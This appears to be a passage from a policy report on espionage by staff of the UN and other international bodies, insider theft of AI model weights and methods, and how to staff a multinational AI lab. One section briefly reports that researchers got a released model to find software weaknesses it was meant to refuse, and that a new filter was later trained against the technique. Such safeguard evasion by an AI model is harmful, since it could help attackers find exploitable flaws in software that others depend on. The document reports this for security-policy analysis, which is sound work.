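None of these six UN officials served out a prison sentence. The prosecutions still removed six suspected agents and helped free several people from Soviet custody, but they also gave Moscow a reason to arrest Americans whom it could trade. A state with no hostages or prisoners to offer might find it harder to get its people back.

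All six cases also concerned American secrets. The charges came from laws that protect US national defence, and no prosecutor accused any of the men of taking a UN document. Those laws may not cover UN files. Investigating the theft of a UN file would also require the UN's cooperation, because the Convention makes UN documents inviolable wherever they are.

### Dismissal and the right of appeal

An organization can punish a spy without going to court. Under the UN's Staff Rules, penalties range from a written censure to demotion and dismissal. The UN must first tell the person the charges and allow time to respond. A dismissed official gets no notice or severance pay, but normally keeps the pension already earned. The UN can also refuse to rehire the person. The OPCW barred a former inspector for life after the Douma leak.

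UN staff can appeal to the UN Dispute Tribunal, and either side can then go to the UN Appeals Tribunal. These two tribunals replaced the Administrative Tribunal in 2009. To justify a dismissal for misconduct, the UN needs clear and convincing evidence, a lower standard than a criminal court's but well above mere suspicion.

Dismissing staff for spying is difficult because the best evidence often comes from a government's intelligence service. The service may tell the head of the organization about an intercepted telephone call but refuse to let the accused official's lawyer examine the intercept. The organization must then keep someone it distrusts, let the official's contract lapse and hope they do not sue, or dismiss them and risk losing the appeal.

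The tribunals have good reason to insist on evidence. Tavadian cites a 1955 judgment by the International Labour Organization's tribunal in the case of David Leff, an American at UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency. Leff had refused to take part in his government's loyalty inquiry, and UNESCO's director-general held this against him. The tribunal pointed out that any of UNESCO's 72 member states could accuse one of its citizens of disloyalty, and that if the director-general helped one state, he would have to help them all.

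Dismissal, the organization's heaviest penalty, also has the least effect on the staff who depend most on their governments. A career official loses a salary and any future in the organization. A seconded official returns to the ministry, which may promote him if it ordered the spying. Gratis personnel keep their pay because it comes from their governments.

### Expulsion by the host state

A host state can also expel a foreign official. This requires much less evidence than a trial and keeps secret sources out of court. Under the 1947 agreement on the UN's headquarters, the United States can expel officials who abuse their right to live in the country through activities outside their official duties. The Secretary of State must approve each expulsion after consulting the Secretary-General.

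Other host countries may have even more freedom. According to the United Nations legal yearbook, the Swiss Federal Tribunal ruled in April 1987 on the case of an international official whom Geneva's authorities wanted to expel. It held that the ordinary law on foreigners applied to such staff unless a federal law or an agreement with an international organization gave them special treatment.

Expulsion is useful when the host is the victim, but it cannot be used against the host's own nationals. A host that was itself spying on the organization could also expel a foreigner who had noticed. The duty to consult offers some protection against this, but the host makes the final decision.

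### Making the state pay

Prosecution, dismissal and expulsion punish the individual. The state that gave the orders loses the agent's access, but often gets the agent back. Nobody in Budapest faced a penalty after the Commission's inquiry into the Hungarian network.

Article 100 sets no penalty of its own, so the UN can use only the Charter's general ones. The General Assembly can expel a state that persistently violates the Charter's principles, but only if the Security Council recommends it, and any of the five permanent members can veto that recommendation. A state can lose its vote in the Assembly for falling two years behind with its contributions, but not for spying.

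The United States has used its position as the UN's host state to punish the Soviet Union. In March 1986 it ordered the Soviet missions to the UN to cut their staff from about 275 to 170 over two years. That September, during the Zakharov affair, it told 25 members of the Soviet mission to leave. These measures probably hurt Soviet intelligence more than another trial would have, because they removed many people at once. But they protected American secrets, and only the host state could impose them.

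Congress also tried financial pressure. A 1985 law required the United States to withhold its share of the salaries that Soviet-bloc officials at the UN handed over to their governments. This reduced the UN's budget, even though the UN had itself opposed the handovers.

The organization could also claim compensation. After extremists in Jerusalem murdered the UN mediator Folke Bernadotte in 1948, the International Court of Justice advised that the UN could bring a claim against a state for harm to its agents and to itself. Israel paid about $54,000 in 1950. A claim over spying would be much harder to win, because the UN would have to link the official's actions to the government and put a monetary value on the secret. The UN also could not sue in the International Court, where only states can be parties to a contested case.

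The European Union has stronger powers, because its Court of Justice can fine a member state that does not comply with a judgment. But someone would first have to prove the breach, which the Hungarian inquiry lacked the powers to do.

A new organization's founding treaty could include penalties for member states that direct spies. If an independent panel found that a state had done so, the state might lose a reserved post, pay into a compensation fund or lose access to secret work for a few years. This would build on the repayment clause in the UN's agreements on gratis personnel and give governments a reason to restrain their intelligence services.

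There are serious objections to penalizing states. States that spy on one another may not want to create a penalty that could later apply to them. A large contributor might leave rather than pay, and take what it had learned with it. The panel could also blame the wrong state if a spy had false papers, as Cherkasov did, or worked for a country other than their own. An organization should therefore penalize a state only for what its government did, not merely because the spy was its national.

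### States that detain international staff

Stronger action against real spies would put honest officials at risk, because governments accuse international staff of spying when it suits them. In August 1979 Polish authorities arrested Alicja Wesołowska, a Polish UN employee who had stopped in Warsaw on her way to a new post in Mongolia. A military court convicted her in a closed trial of spying for a NATO country and sentenced her to seven years. She remained in prison until 1984.

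The charge against her is still hard to judge because outsiders could not examine the evidence. If she had spied in her private time, her immunity would not have covered it. But the UN could not check whether Poland was punishing her for official work, and she had no practical way to enforce her immunity herself. As Tavadian notes, states owe the organization and each other a duty to respect immunity, so staff normally have to rely on their employer to assert it.

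A UN human rights body had asked Dumitru Mazilu, a Romanian jurist, to write a report on young people. From 1986, Romania stopped him from travelling to Geneva and said he was too ill to work, though it did not convict him of spying. Mazilu managed to send letters saying that he was under police pressure.

On 15 December 1989 the International Court of Justice advised unanimously that Mazilu was an expert on mission. It held that experts have immunity even when they work in their home country, and that their own state must respect this immunity unless it made a reservation when it joined the Convention. A revolution overthrew the Romanian government the following week, so the opinion helped later experts more than Mazilu.

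The largest current case is in Yemen, where the Houthis, an armed movement that is not the internationally recognized government, control the capital and much of the north. In June 2024 they seized 13 UN staff in a wave of raids and said they had uncovered an American and Israeli spy network. They have detained many more since. The UN counted 73 staff in custody in June 2026, according to Khabar Agency's *UN Reports 73 Staff Detained by Houthis, Demands Immediate Release* (2026). Xinhua's *Senior UN official calls for release of UN staff detained in Yemen* (2026) put the number at around 70 on 25 November.

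An October report, Patrika's *यमन में हूतियों की कैद में 77 UN कर्मचारी* (2026), put the number of UN staff held by the Houthis in Yemen at 77, including former staff. It added that eight aid workers accused of spying could be sentenced to death.

Two UN staff have died in Houthi custody. The second was Mohammad el Shami of the UN Human Rights Office, according to The National's *UN outrage as staff member dies in Houthi custody* (2026). The Houthis released his body in late October 2026. According to Xinhua's *UN calls for release of staffers detained by Houthis* (2026), his family said he had died about a month earlier but that they had only recently learned of it. The UN has asked for an independent investigation and access to the other detainees.

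The Houthis have not publicly shown evidence that would justify these detentions. Past spying by UN staff makes such accusations easier to believe, but it is not evidence against any particular person. A human rights officer's job is to collect information about abuses that the authorities may want to hide, and a hostile government can easily call this espionage.

The American courts were right that spying is not an official act, but a government can misuse this rule by calling official work spying. The six Soviet officials had lawyers, and the judges explained their rulings in public. The Houthis, by contrast, are holding some UN staff in places the UN still does not know.

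## What staff at AI companies can give away, and how access is controlled now

Punishing a spy does not bring back what the spy took, and an AI company could lose a great deal because model weights are expensive to produce and cheap to use. RAND (2024), an American research organization, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models. It estimates that someone with such weights could run the model for less than a cent per thousand words. RAND also counted one leading model, and arguably a second, that had already leaked permanently.

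### Weights, methods, outputs and the training process

A frontier model's weights take up terabytes. Nobody could memorize them, but they could fit on a portable drive. Anyone with unrestricted access to the files could copy them easily, according to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?*

The size of a model's weights still helps the defender, because a large transfer takes time and is easier to notice. Suppose the weights take up two terabytes, and the only connection out of the computers that hold them carries one megabit per second. Sending all the weights would take about six months, while sending a page of notes would take a fraction of a second.

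Training methods are harder to protect than weights. They include a model's architecture (its structure before training) and techniques that make training cheaper or more effective. RAND pointed out that an engineer can carry an architecture out in their head. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights, Thiergart (2025) said some of these secrets amount to a couple of lines of code. But a thief who has only the methods still needs data and computing power to train a model. A state with large data centres might gain a lot from the methods alone, while a group without such data centres would want the weights.

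Insiders can also give away the outputs of unreleased models. A rival can train its own model to imitate them, a technique called distillation. This usually takes many outputs, so collecting them should show up in the company's logs. A single output can also be dangerous. Staff who test whether a model could help someone make a chemical weapon may see instructions they could remember.

Someone who can change the training data or code could sabotage a model without taking anything, by making it slightly worse in ways that colleagues mistake for bad luck. Thiergart expects states to have more reason to do this once AI systems do much of the research on their successors, because a delay of weeks might then put a developer permanently behind.

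| What an insider could take or damage | Fits on a drive | Fits in a person's memory | What could limit the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Yes | No | Very few people with access to the files, and slow connections out |
| Training methods | Yes | Often | Small teams that share only what the work requires |
| Outputs of unreleased models | Yes | A few answers | Logs of questions and answers |
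| The training process | Nothing has to leave | Nothing has to leave | A second person who checks each change |

Compartmentalization suits model weights because few people need the files. Sella Nevo, the RAND study's lead author, told AI Frontiers that most work in the labs does not require direct access to a frontier model's full weights. Staff can use the model through an interface that returns answers without giving them the files. Many more people need to know the methods, including the researchers who improve them and the engineers who make the model run faster.

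If each person has a 0.5 per cent chance of being an informant, as assumed earlier, the chance of at least one informant is about 5 per cent among ten people who can access the model weights and about 26 per cent among 60 people who have to know a training method.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND defined five security levels by the attackers each should stop. Level 1 is meant for amateurs, level 2 for professional hackers who make a modest effort, and level 3 for criminal syndicates and ordinary insiders. Level 4 is meant for routine operations by leading state agencies, and level 5 for their highest-priority operations. An employee recruited by a foreign intelligence service falls under the upper levels, because the service can support that person with hackers, money and years of planning.

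Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) wrote a first draft of detailed requirements for level 5 in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. They assume an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts and a budget of up to $1 billion. A company would keep its weights on isolated computers inside a larger network with no outside connection. Hardware would limit how fast data could leave. Staff would have to test and sign code before running it on those computers.

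The company would also assign every job one of five sensitivity grades. All staff would fill in a long questionnaire modelled on the US government's form for security clearances. Staff in the third grade would have to report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs. Those in the fourth would also give notice of travel, and the company would interview them and their referees. The fifth grade would be for the custodians of the weights, who would accept some restrictions even after leaving.

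Under the draft, the company would rescreen staff in the lowest grade every 18 months and those in the highest every 13 months. A NATO clearance can last seven to ten years. Two people would have to approve sensitive operations on the weights, and at least one would have to be a custodian. Only custodians could enter the protected areas without an escort, and even they could not enter alone.

Thiergart and colleagues doubt that a company can vet people well enough by itself. Like a UN personnel office, it cannot access police or intelligence files. They suggest companies may need government help, perhaps through classified contracts or new laws.

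Strict security also slows research. Thiergart thought that the extreme compartmentalization usual in secret American programmes would reduce AI companies' productivity too much, and that government clearances took too long. Engineers can refuse to live in a remote guarded town because other companies want to hire them. Nevo replied to AI Frontiers that the strictest rules would affect only small groups working directly on the most sensitive parts.

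### Where the companies stand

In May 2025 Thiergart estimated that most leading labs were finishing level 2 and moving towards level 3. The most advanced might have had some level 4 measures, and others were well behind. The companies had published no ratings to check this personal estimate against.

In the draft standard of March 2026, level 5 is still a goal for 2028 or 2029. People from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the draft, but their companies have not necessarily agreed to adopt it. According to the draft, the specialized chips AI companies can buy lack some of the protections it requires. So the labs were probably still well short of level 5 that spring.

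OpenAI has tightened limits on access to sensitive information, vetted staff more closely and added biometric checks in its offices, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI clamps down on security after foreign spying threats*, a summary of a 2025 press report. The company began these changes in 2024 and sped them up after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a rival model in January 2025. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distilling its models, which means using their answers to train another model. Vetting staff would do little to prevent this, because outsiders can collect answers from a public product. But the suspected copying seems to have made OpenAI take all kinds of theft more seriously.

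### Linwei Ding's theft from Google

Linwei Ding, a Chinese software engineer, joined Google in 2019. According to the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he uploaded more than two thousand pages of confidential material to a personal account between May 2022 and April 2023. The files described Google's AI chips and the software that joins thousands of them into a supercomputer. A Chinese start-up was recruiting him when the uploads began, and by early 2023 he was also setting up his own company in China. He told investors that he could build such a supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. He downloaded the files to his own computer in December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned.

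Google detected the theft and reported it, according to The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*. But Ding had been uploading files for about a year and was still working there eight months after he stopped. He apparently had no plan to steal files when Google hired him, so a check at hiring could not have found one.

In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Ding of seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. The espionage counts required proof that he meant the theft to benefit a foreign government or knew that it would. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reported that Judge Vince Chhabria threw out those counts in August. Ding had applied for a Chinese government talent programme, but the judge found no sign that any of his colleagues in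 China were affiliated with the government, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026).

On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Ding is appealing. In October the United States imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities tied to him (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*).

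Ding's case is good evidence that one employee can take valuable AI secrets, though he took designs, not model weights. It does little to show that China's government was behind the theft. If American prosecutors could not prove a link to a state even with the FBI's help, an international panel deciding whether to penalize a state would probably struggle too.

### How Anthropic's foreign staff lost access in June 2026

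The US government considered restricting AI staff by nationality before it imposed such a rule. According to press reports cited in Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, officials had suggested barring foreign employees from the most advanced models, but industry objections kept the idea out of an executive order in early June 2026. Around the same time, a presidential memorandum told defence and intelligence agencies to offer AI companies help with security, including staff vetting.

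On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards, for a small group of cybersecurity partners. Amazon researchers then found a way to make Fable identify software weaknesses that it should have refused to look for.

On Friday 12 June the Commerce Department required a licence before any foreign person, anywhere, could use either model. In its letter, the department warned that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia could exploit the models, according to a Reuters report relayed by Kim (2026) in *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse*. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details of the concern. The order covered the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic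 could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone.

In *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, Lawrence (2026) reports that a senior official blamed the export controls on Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the government's concerns. Anthropic replied that weaker models could find the same software flaws. The company had an interest in saying so, but it named the models, so others could test its claim.

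On 26 June the government let a limited set of American organizations use Mythos again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. According to *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026), the company had by then trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time. It had also promised the government earlier access to future models.

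Nobody had accused an Anthropic employee of disloyalty. The dispute was about users bypassing a safeguard, which an American could do as easily as a foreigner, so the episode provides little evidence about the risk from foreign staff. It does show that a government can cut off their access overnight. In October a senior Pentagon official threatened to use export controls again if AI companies did not cooperate, according to The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*.

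### Deemed exports

The order could reach staff in California because of the deemed export rule. Under US law, releasing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country. An American company therefore needs a licence before an Indian engineer on its staff can open a controlled design, if sending that design to India would require one. US citizens and permanent residents do not count as foreign persons.

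Chip makers and defence contractors have worked under this rule for decades. Their technology control plans set out who may see what, how the company screens those people and how it protects the files. Each licence application covers one person, and the company must keep that person away from the controlled work while the application is pending. Some exceptions let nationals of partner countries see certain technology without a licence, but Just Security found no comparable exception for Chinese nationals.

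AI models complicate access control because they can produce controlled information that nobody has stored in a file. A company may not know in advance whether a model's answer, for example about a pathogen, will count as controlled technology. Companies in other industries log who opens which stored files. Just Security recommends that AI labs instead log staff prompts to internal models and the models' outputs.

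### Vetting graded by access

Just Security proposes that labs vet people according to the harm they could do with their access. Most employees would only have their immigration status checked and their names compared with government lists of restricted people. Staff who use unreleased models or test them for dangerous abilities would be asked about continuing contacts, business ties and regular travel to certain countries. The few who could move a model's weights or switch off its safeguards would undergo something close to a government clearance, with continuous checks.

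State employment law is one obstacle to vetting. If a California employer hires an outside firm to investigate a candidate's background, it must tell the candidate and offer a copy of the report. That report could reveal what investigators know about a foreign intelligence service. Just Security suggests that the government keep such information and give the lab only a recommendation. This would protect the sources, but the lab would have to trust a conclusion without seeing the evidence, as General Groves did with Fuchs.

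Grading by access works better for weights than for methods, because it is easier for a lab to list everyone who can open a file than everyone who has picked up an important idea in a meeting. Researchers who know the most valuable training methods may need close vetting even if they have no access to the weights.

### The argument over foreign researchers

American AI companies depend heavily on people from abroad. According to figures in Just Security, about 70 per cent of leading AI researchers based in the United States in July 2023 were foreign-born or had studied abroad. Of the researchers who published at NeurIPS 2024 and other leading AI conferences, 38 per cent had earned their first degree in China, up from 29 per cent five years earlier. Of those educated in China, 72 per cent worked at American institutions.

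These figures measure birthplace and education, not citizenship, so they overstate how many people a rule on foreign nationals would affect. They also cover researchers in general, because the companies do not publish figures for their own staff. Even so, Semafor judged in *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* that a lasting rule like the one of 12 June could make developing frontier models in the United States unprofitable or even illegal.

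There are serious reasons to restrict some foreign staff. A government can pressure an employee through relatives at home, as the Chinese reporters at the UN feared. American investigators also cannot easily question a candidate's old neighbours in China, and AI Frontiers warns that they might be unable to finish checks on many of the people a secret project would want. If a single custodian copies the weights, the company cannot get them back.

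Opponents of broad restrictions reply that China is the main alternative employer and is recruiting hard, even among researchers with no ties to the country. Thiergart argued that the United States should treat anyone who wants to join its side and can pass new kinds of checks as an asset. Spies are also rare, so a ban would exclude many loyal people for each spy it stopped, and it would miss spies who are citizens.

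The case for restrictions is much stronger for the few people who can copy weights than for researchers in general. A company can move someone with that access to other work with little disruption. If it shuts out a foreign researcher who knows its training methods, that person can take the knowledge to a competitor, perhaps in the country the company was worried about.

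## Staffing a multinational AI laboratory

A multinational AI lab would answer to several governments, while AI companies usually answer to one. Europe is about to try a mild version of such a lab. On 2 December 2026, France, Germany and five other states launched the European Future AI Initiative with the European Commission. The French presidency's press release, *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026), describes a non-profit lab based on open science, with more than €1 billion in initial funding. The lab should begin work in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*.

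Other proposals would have states jointly build the world's most advanced models and keep at least some of them secret. Espionage by member states could do far more damage to such a lab.

### What the proposals provide for staff

The best-known idea for a multinational AI laboratory is a "CERN for AI", named after the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) notes that the phrase can cover anything from a shared pool of computing power to a joint developer of frontier models. It also argues that protecting one shared developer may be easier than protecting many, since each extra developer adds risks. This approach works well against outsiders but less well against the lab's owners, because each of them has a legitimate way to get people inside.

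*Building CERN for AI*, a blueprint by the European think tank CFG, gives the most detail about how people would work. Programmes would fall into two security tiers. Partner universities and companies could do most of the lower-tier work, while in-house teams, often with a security liaison, would do the sensitive work. Full members, but not partial members, would have access to upper-tier models. The blueprint also recommends avoiding the hiring restrictions that have troubled other EU bodies. It cites as a benefit that scientists would take techniques back to their home institutions.

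Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) took almost the opposite view in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*. MAGIC would be the only body in the world allowed to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. Its scientists would work in compartments, undergo background checks and "lifestyle monitoring", and sign secrecy agreements backed by the threat of prison. They could not work on similar projects after leaving. The lab would choose them for expertise, lack of conflicts of interest, security and, as far as possible, a spread of nationalities. *Taking control* (2023), another statement of the plan, adds security clearances.

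Hausenloy and colleagues do not say who would carry out the consortium's monitoring and background checks, although that choice determines whether a home state could clear its own spy. They cite the Manhattan Project as evidence that secrets can be kept, because the US military hid its nature from 1942 to 1946, when up to 130,000 people worked on it. It is a poor example, since Fuchs was giving the project's designs to the Soviet Union for much of that time.

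A third model is Intelsat, the organization that Western states founded in 1964 to own a global satellite network. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains that an American company, COMSAT, managed the system at first and paid other companies to develop the technology. Members had free access to all inventions and technical data. However, US arms export rules made it hard for Intelsat to obtain technical information from military satellite systems.

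Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), which its author presents as work in progress, sets out a draft treaty for such a project. The project would have nine founding members, and the United States would hold 52 per cent of the votes. It would hire a company such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind to build the models. If the technology allows, the project would encrypt the weights and give each founder a part, so that nobody could decrypt them unless two thirds of the founders agreed.

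The draft treaty has no rules on the nationality, vetting or secondment of staff. It suggests that the AI's instructions should prevent loyalty to any single country, but has no similar provision for the people who would train the AI.

### Sorting what members may have

The staffing design below is an inference from these proposals and from the history of spying in other organizations; none of the proposals contains it. Suppose five states own a lab that has 200 staff and builds frontier models too dangerous to publish, and one of the five hosts it.

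Before it hires anyone, the lab needs to decide what would count as theft by a member government, because a government cannot really steal something it is entitled to receive. The owners could agree on three classes of assets.

| Class | Examples | What a member's spy would be doing |
|---|---|---|
| Every member receives it by right | Use of finished models, safety test results, reports of accidents | Getting early what the ministry will soon have anyway |
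| Kept from outsiders only | Training methods, code, most research results | Avoiding the proper channel, and perhaps exposing the secret to a non-member |
| No member may take it | Full weights, models without safeguards, dangerous answers, control of training | Stealing from the other owners |

The main harm from spying on the first class of material is unfairness, and the lab can remove most of the incentive by giving every member the same material on the same day. Only the third class requires full security measures against members.

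Training methods are the hardest to classify as secret or shareable. A member with large data centres could use them to build its own model and leave. But if 100 people know the methods, the chance of at least one informant is about 39 per cent on the earlier assumptions, and people on secondment would still remember them when they went home. An engineer who used one there would be furthering one of CFG's aims, but might face prison under MAGIC, which would vet research before sharing it even with scientists from member countries.

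It is probably better to share the methods, because a secrecy rule that the lab can't enforce would mostly bind the honest members. The owners could guard against a breakaway by limiting computing power instead, since a large data centre is much harder to hide than an idea. Forethought would have members promise not to train models above a certain size without the project's approval.

This choice means outsiders could steal the methods from whichever of the five governments guarded them worst. A member government should therefore have to meet the lab's own security standard before it receives the methods in writing.

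### Direct employment or secondment

The 200 staff might divide like this:

| Group | Number | Access | Employer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Custodians of the weights | 10 | The weights, only in pairs | The lab |
| Testers of dangerous abilities | 20 | Answers in one field, such as chemistry | The lab |
| Security and audit staff | 10 | Records of who did what, but not the weights | The lab |
| Researchers and engineers | 100 | Training methods, and models through an interface | The lab, with up to 30 on secondment |
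| Applications and administration | 60 | Finished models | The lab or a home government |

Secondment would get scarce specialists into the lab quickly. Smaller members would also get trained people back when the secondments ended, which may be their main reason for joining. A ban on secondment could limit the lab to people willing to give up a secure job. UNMOVIC faced this problem when it replaced seconded inspectors with UN employees.

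The case against secondment is that the home government has a hold over the person's next job. That matters little for someone who works on training methods that the government may have anyway, but it matters a great deal for a custodian. The lab should therefore employ all ten custodians itself, on long contracts, and require proof that they have left government service. It should also pay them for a year or two after they leave the lab, on condition that they do not work for any member's own AI programme.

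AI differs from nuclear physics here because most of the best people work for companies, not governments. If the lab hired a company to build its models, as in the Intelsat plan, the people who knew most would be the company's employees, under the company's national law, rather than the lab's own staff or people on loan to it. In June 2026 a US order on two models cut off Anthropic's foreign staff overnight. A joint project that relied on an American contractor would need a standing licence for all members' nationals that the US government could not withdraw on its own, and the US might well refuse to grant one.

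### Who vets

The lab could accept home-state clearance, as NATO does, for the 160 people in the last two groups, because all five governments would want to keep the training methods from outsiders.

The other 40 people would either have access to things their own governments might want to steal or watch the people who had that access. For these 40, the home state should supply evidence and the lab should decide whether to grant access. A panel of five vetting officers, one from each state, would read the home state's report, and the officer from that state would not vote. The home state could send new evidence later, but it could not end someone's access by withdrawing a clearance.

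Governments would have strong grounds to object. Few would want four foreign officials to read about their citizens' debts and love affairs, and a collection of such reports would be very useful to spy recruiters looking for targets. The panel could read each report on the premises and keep only its decision and the reasons. Even so, some governments would send reports with very little detail. The panel would then have to refuse the candidate or rely on interviews and its own enquiries.

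Even full reports might not be enough. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that conventional background checks may not stop infiltrators backed by a capable state, and describes deceptive schemes to get remote jobs at American companies. The lab would have to rely more on monitoring staff after they arrive. The draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues calls for an insider threat programme with a multidisciplinary response team. In a multinational lab, that team would also need members of several nationalities, because whoever runs the monitoring can choose to ignore what they find.

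### Which work to divide

The lab should put the model weights in one compartment and each field of dangerous testing in its own. It should otherwise leave the 100 researchers free to talk to one another. They would learn about each other's failures sooner, and the lab would lose little, since the researchers' governments could have the methods anyway.

The earlier leak calculation gives about a 5 per cent chance that at least one of ten custodians is an informant. The chance rises to about 40 per cent if governments target those posts, which they probably would, so the lab should plan for an informant among the custodians.

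Splitting encrypted weights among the founders, as Forethought suggests, would protect stored copies from a member that seized a data centre. It would give less protection against staff. Unless someone finds a practical way to run the model without decrypting its weights, the people who manage the computers it runs on could copy the weights while they are decrypted.

Keeping people away from the weights would also hinder research. One of the programmes CFG wants is interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, and its researchers need to examine the weights or the activity they produce. The lab could let them run approved experiments on the protected computers and take away only measurements, but this would slow some of the safety research that justifies having a joint lab.

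### Where to require mixed teams

Joint ownership does not by itself produce a mixed staff. The Joint Institute for Nuclear Research at Dubna, near Moscow, has fifteen member states, two of them suspended. According to *Scientific Research as a Weapon in Russia's Hybrid War in Europe* (2026), a paper critical of the institute, Russia pays more than 80 per cent of the budget, and Russian citizens make up 93 per cent of the staff. A host state will often supply most of the staff unless a rule prevents it.

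The lab should require mixed teams only for acts that need more than one person. These include moving the weights, switching off a safeguard, changing the data or code for a major training run, and signing a safety report. Researchers could form groups as they liked.

Suppose five states each supply two of the ten custodians. The custodians can form 45 pairs, five of which come from a single state. If two of the states are close allies, another four pairs combine a national of one with a national of the other. The lab could forbid all nine and still have 36 pairs for its duty roster. As the collusion calculation showed, shared interests between governments matter more than the number of nationalities on the staff.

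A small member may not have two citizens who are good enough and willing to live under these rules. In that case the lab should leave the place empty or fill it from a country outside the five. It should also avoid requiring one person from every state, because any member could then halt the lab by telling its nationals to stay at home.

### Waivers, crimes and penalties for states

*The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal article, cites CERN's founding convention among its member states and its separate agreements with Switzerland and France on its legal status. A multinational AI lab would also need a founding treaty to set out what member states owe one another, and a seat agreement with the host country to deal with police and courts.

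The seat agreement should make it a crime to take the lab's withheld assets, whichever state benefits, since ordinary espionage laws may not cover such thefts. It should also provide that such a theft is never an official act, so there is no immunity to waive. A host could abuse these rules by accusing an honest tester of theft to get her files. If the lab said she had been doing her job, three judges from states with no interest in the case could decide within two weeks whether she had. The host could hold her until then but could not search the lab.

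This would help little if the host had ordered the theft, or if the thief had already returned to the state that ordered it. The founding treaty therefore needs penalties for states that direct a theft, such as losing their custodian posts or waiting longer for new models.

The best argument against such penalties is that the lab would impose them only on members it could risk offending. Under Forethought's draft, enforcing the agreement would take two thirds of the votes. The United States would have 52 per cent, so it could block any penalty against itself, while the other founders, with 15 per cent between them, could not. An accused state should have no vote on its own case, but the United States might not join on those terms. The other members would then have to decide whether a lab that cannot punish its largest owner is still better than no lab.

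### Would publishing everything remove the motive to spy?

CERN has little need for safeguards against espionage. Its 1953 convention bars it from military work and requires it to publish its results or otherwise make them generally available. *The Black Hole Case* reports that nearly 9,000 physicists were officially involved in CERN's experiments by 2009. A government that planted an agent among them would mostly learn results before they were published.

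Some people want to run a joint AI lab in the same way. An article in the Taipei Times (2025) called for an "Airbus for AI" that would train open-source base models and give them away. The new European lab also plans to work through open science. If a lab's models are safe to publish, this is the right approach, and most of the staffing design above would waste money.

CERN's most valuable possession is its collider, which nobody can copy like a file. States can share the physics freely because they still have to come to Geneva to do the experiments. An AI lab that published its model's weights would be giving away the equivalent of the collider, and nobody could take the weights back if someone later found that the model could help make a biological weapon.

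CFG proposes a sensible compromise between openness and security. The lab would publish its models at first, license the weights to selected firms once publication became too risky, and finally offer the most dangerous models only as a service on its own computers. CFG would also specify in the blueprint what would trigger wider clearances and stricter vetting.

Switching from open to closed research would be difficult because the lab would suddenly have to vet people it had hired for open work, perhaps refuse some, and tell the others to stop talking to colleagues outside. An open lab that might make this switch should tell recruits so when they join, and keep the future custodians' work separate from the beginning. Even a lab that always published would have to guard against sabotage.

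### Reporting home openly

Another objection is that some spying may help. If five states gave up building their own frontier models, each would want to know that the others were not secretly using the joint one. A staff member who reported to their own government could reassure it, and a state that trusted the lab would have less reason to start a rival programme.

Arms control treaties have long allowed states to monitor one another by satellite. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would likewise let each party use its own technical means to check compliance without interference from the others. It would also protect people who report violations.

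But a secret informant is a poor inspector. His government cannot show his report to other members without exposing him, and members without an informant get no reassurance. Someone who sends home news about cheating can also just as easily send home the answers from a weapons test.

Declared liaison officers could openly provide the useful part of what states might otherwise seek from their nationals on staff. Each of the five states would send and pay its own officer, without claiming that the officer was an international civil servant. All five officers would see the same records at the same time, including how much computing power each project used, who had opened the weights and what the auditors had found. They could report all of this home, but would have no access to the weights or the dangerous answers. A staff member who received questions from their ministry could then refer it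 to its liaison officer, which is easier than flatly refusing. CFG uses similar reasoning when it puts national political representatives on the board, so that a show of neutrality does not allow "backdoor influence".

Liaison officers might try to recruit compatriots, as Hungary's did in Brussels, so staff should have to report any private conversation with an officer about their work. The lab's managers could also show the officers false records. To reduce this risk, the lab could give technical staff a dissent channel with the power to resolve safety concerns. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes such a channel for a project run by the US government alone, with a surrogate who could speak for staff to keep them anonymous. In a multinational lab, the surrogate should not come from the state the complaint is about.

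Liaison officers would satisfy a government that wanted reassurance. A government that wanted the weights would go on trying to get them.

### Would strict controls drive researchers away?

The researchers a lab needs can usually find well-paid work elsewhere. MAGIC's conditions look especially unattractive, since a scientist would give up much of her privacy, risk prison for a careless conversation and have to leave her field afterward. Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge that such centralization could limit innovation.

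Forethought is more hopeful, suggesting that some of the best American researchers might be reluctant to work for a purely national government project, and would put up with arduous security for an international one. This is plausible for people who worry about one country controlling very powerful AI. But it is still a guess, and nobody knows how many would still be willing after three years of having to report every foreign friend.

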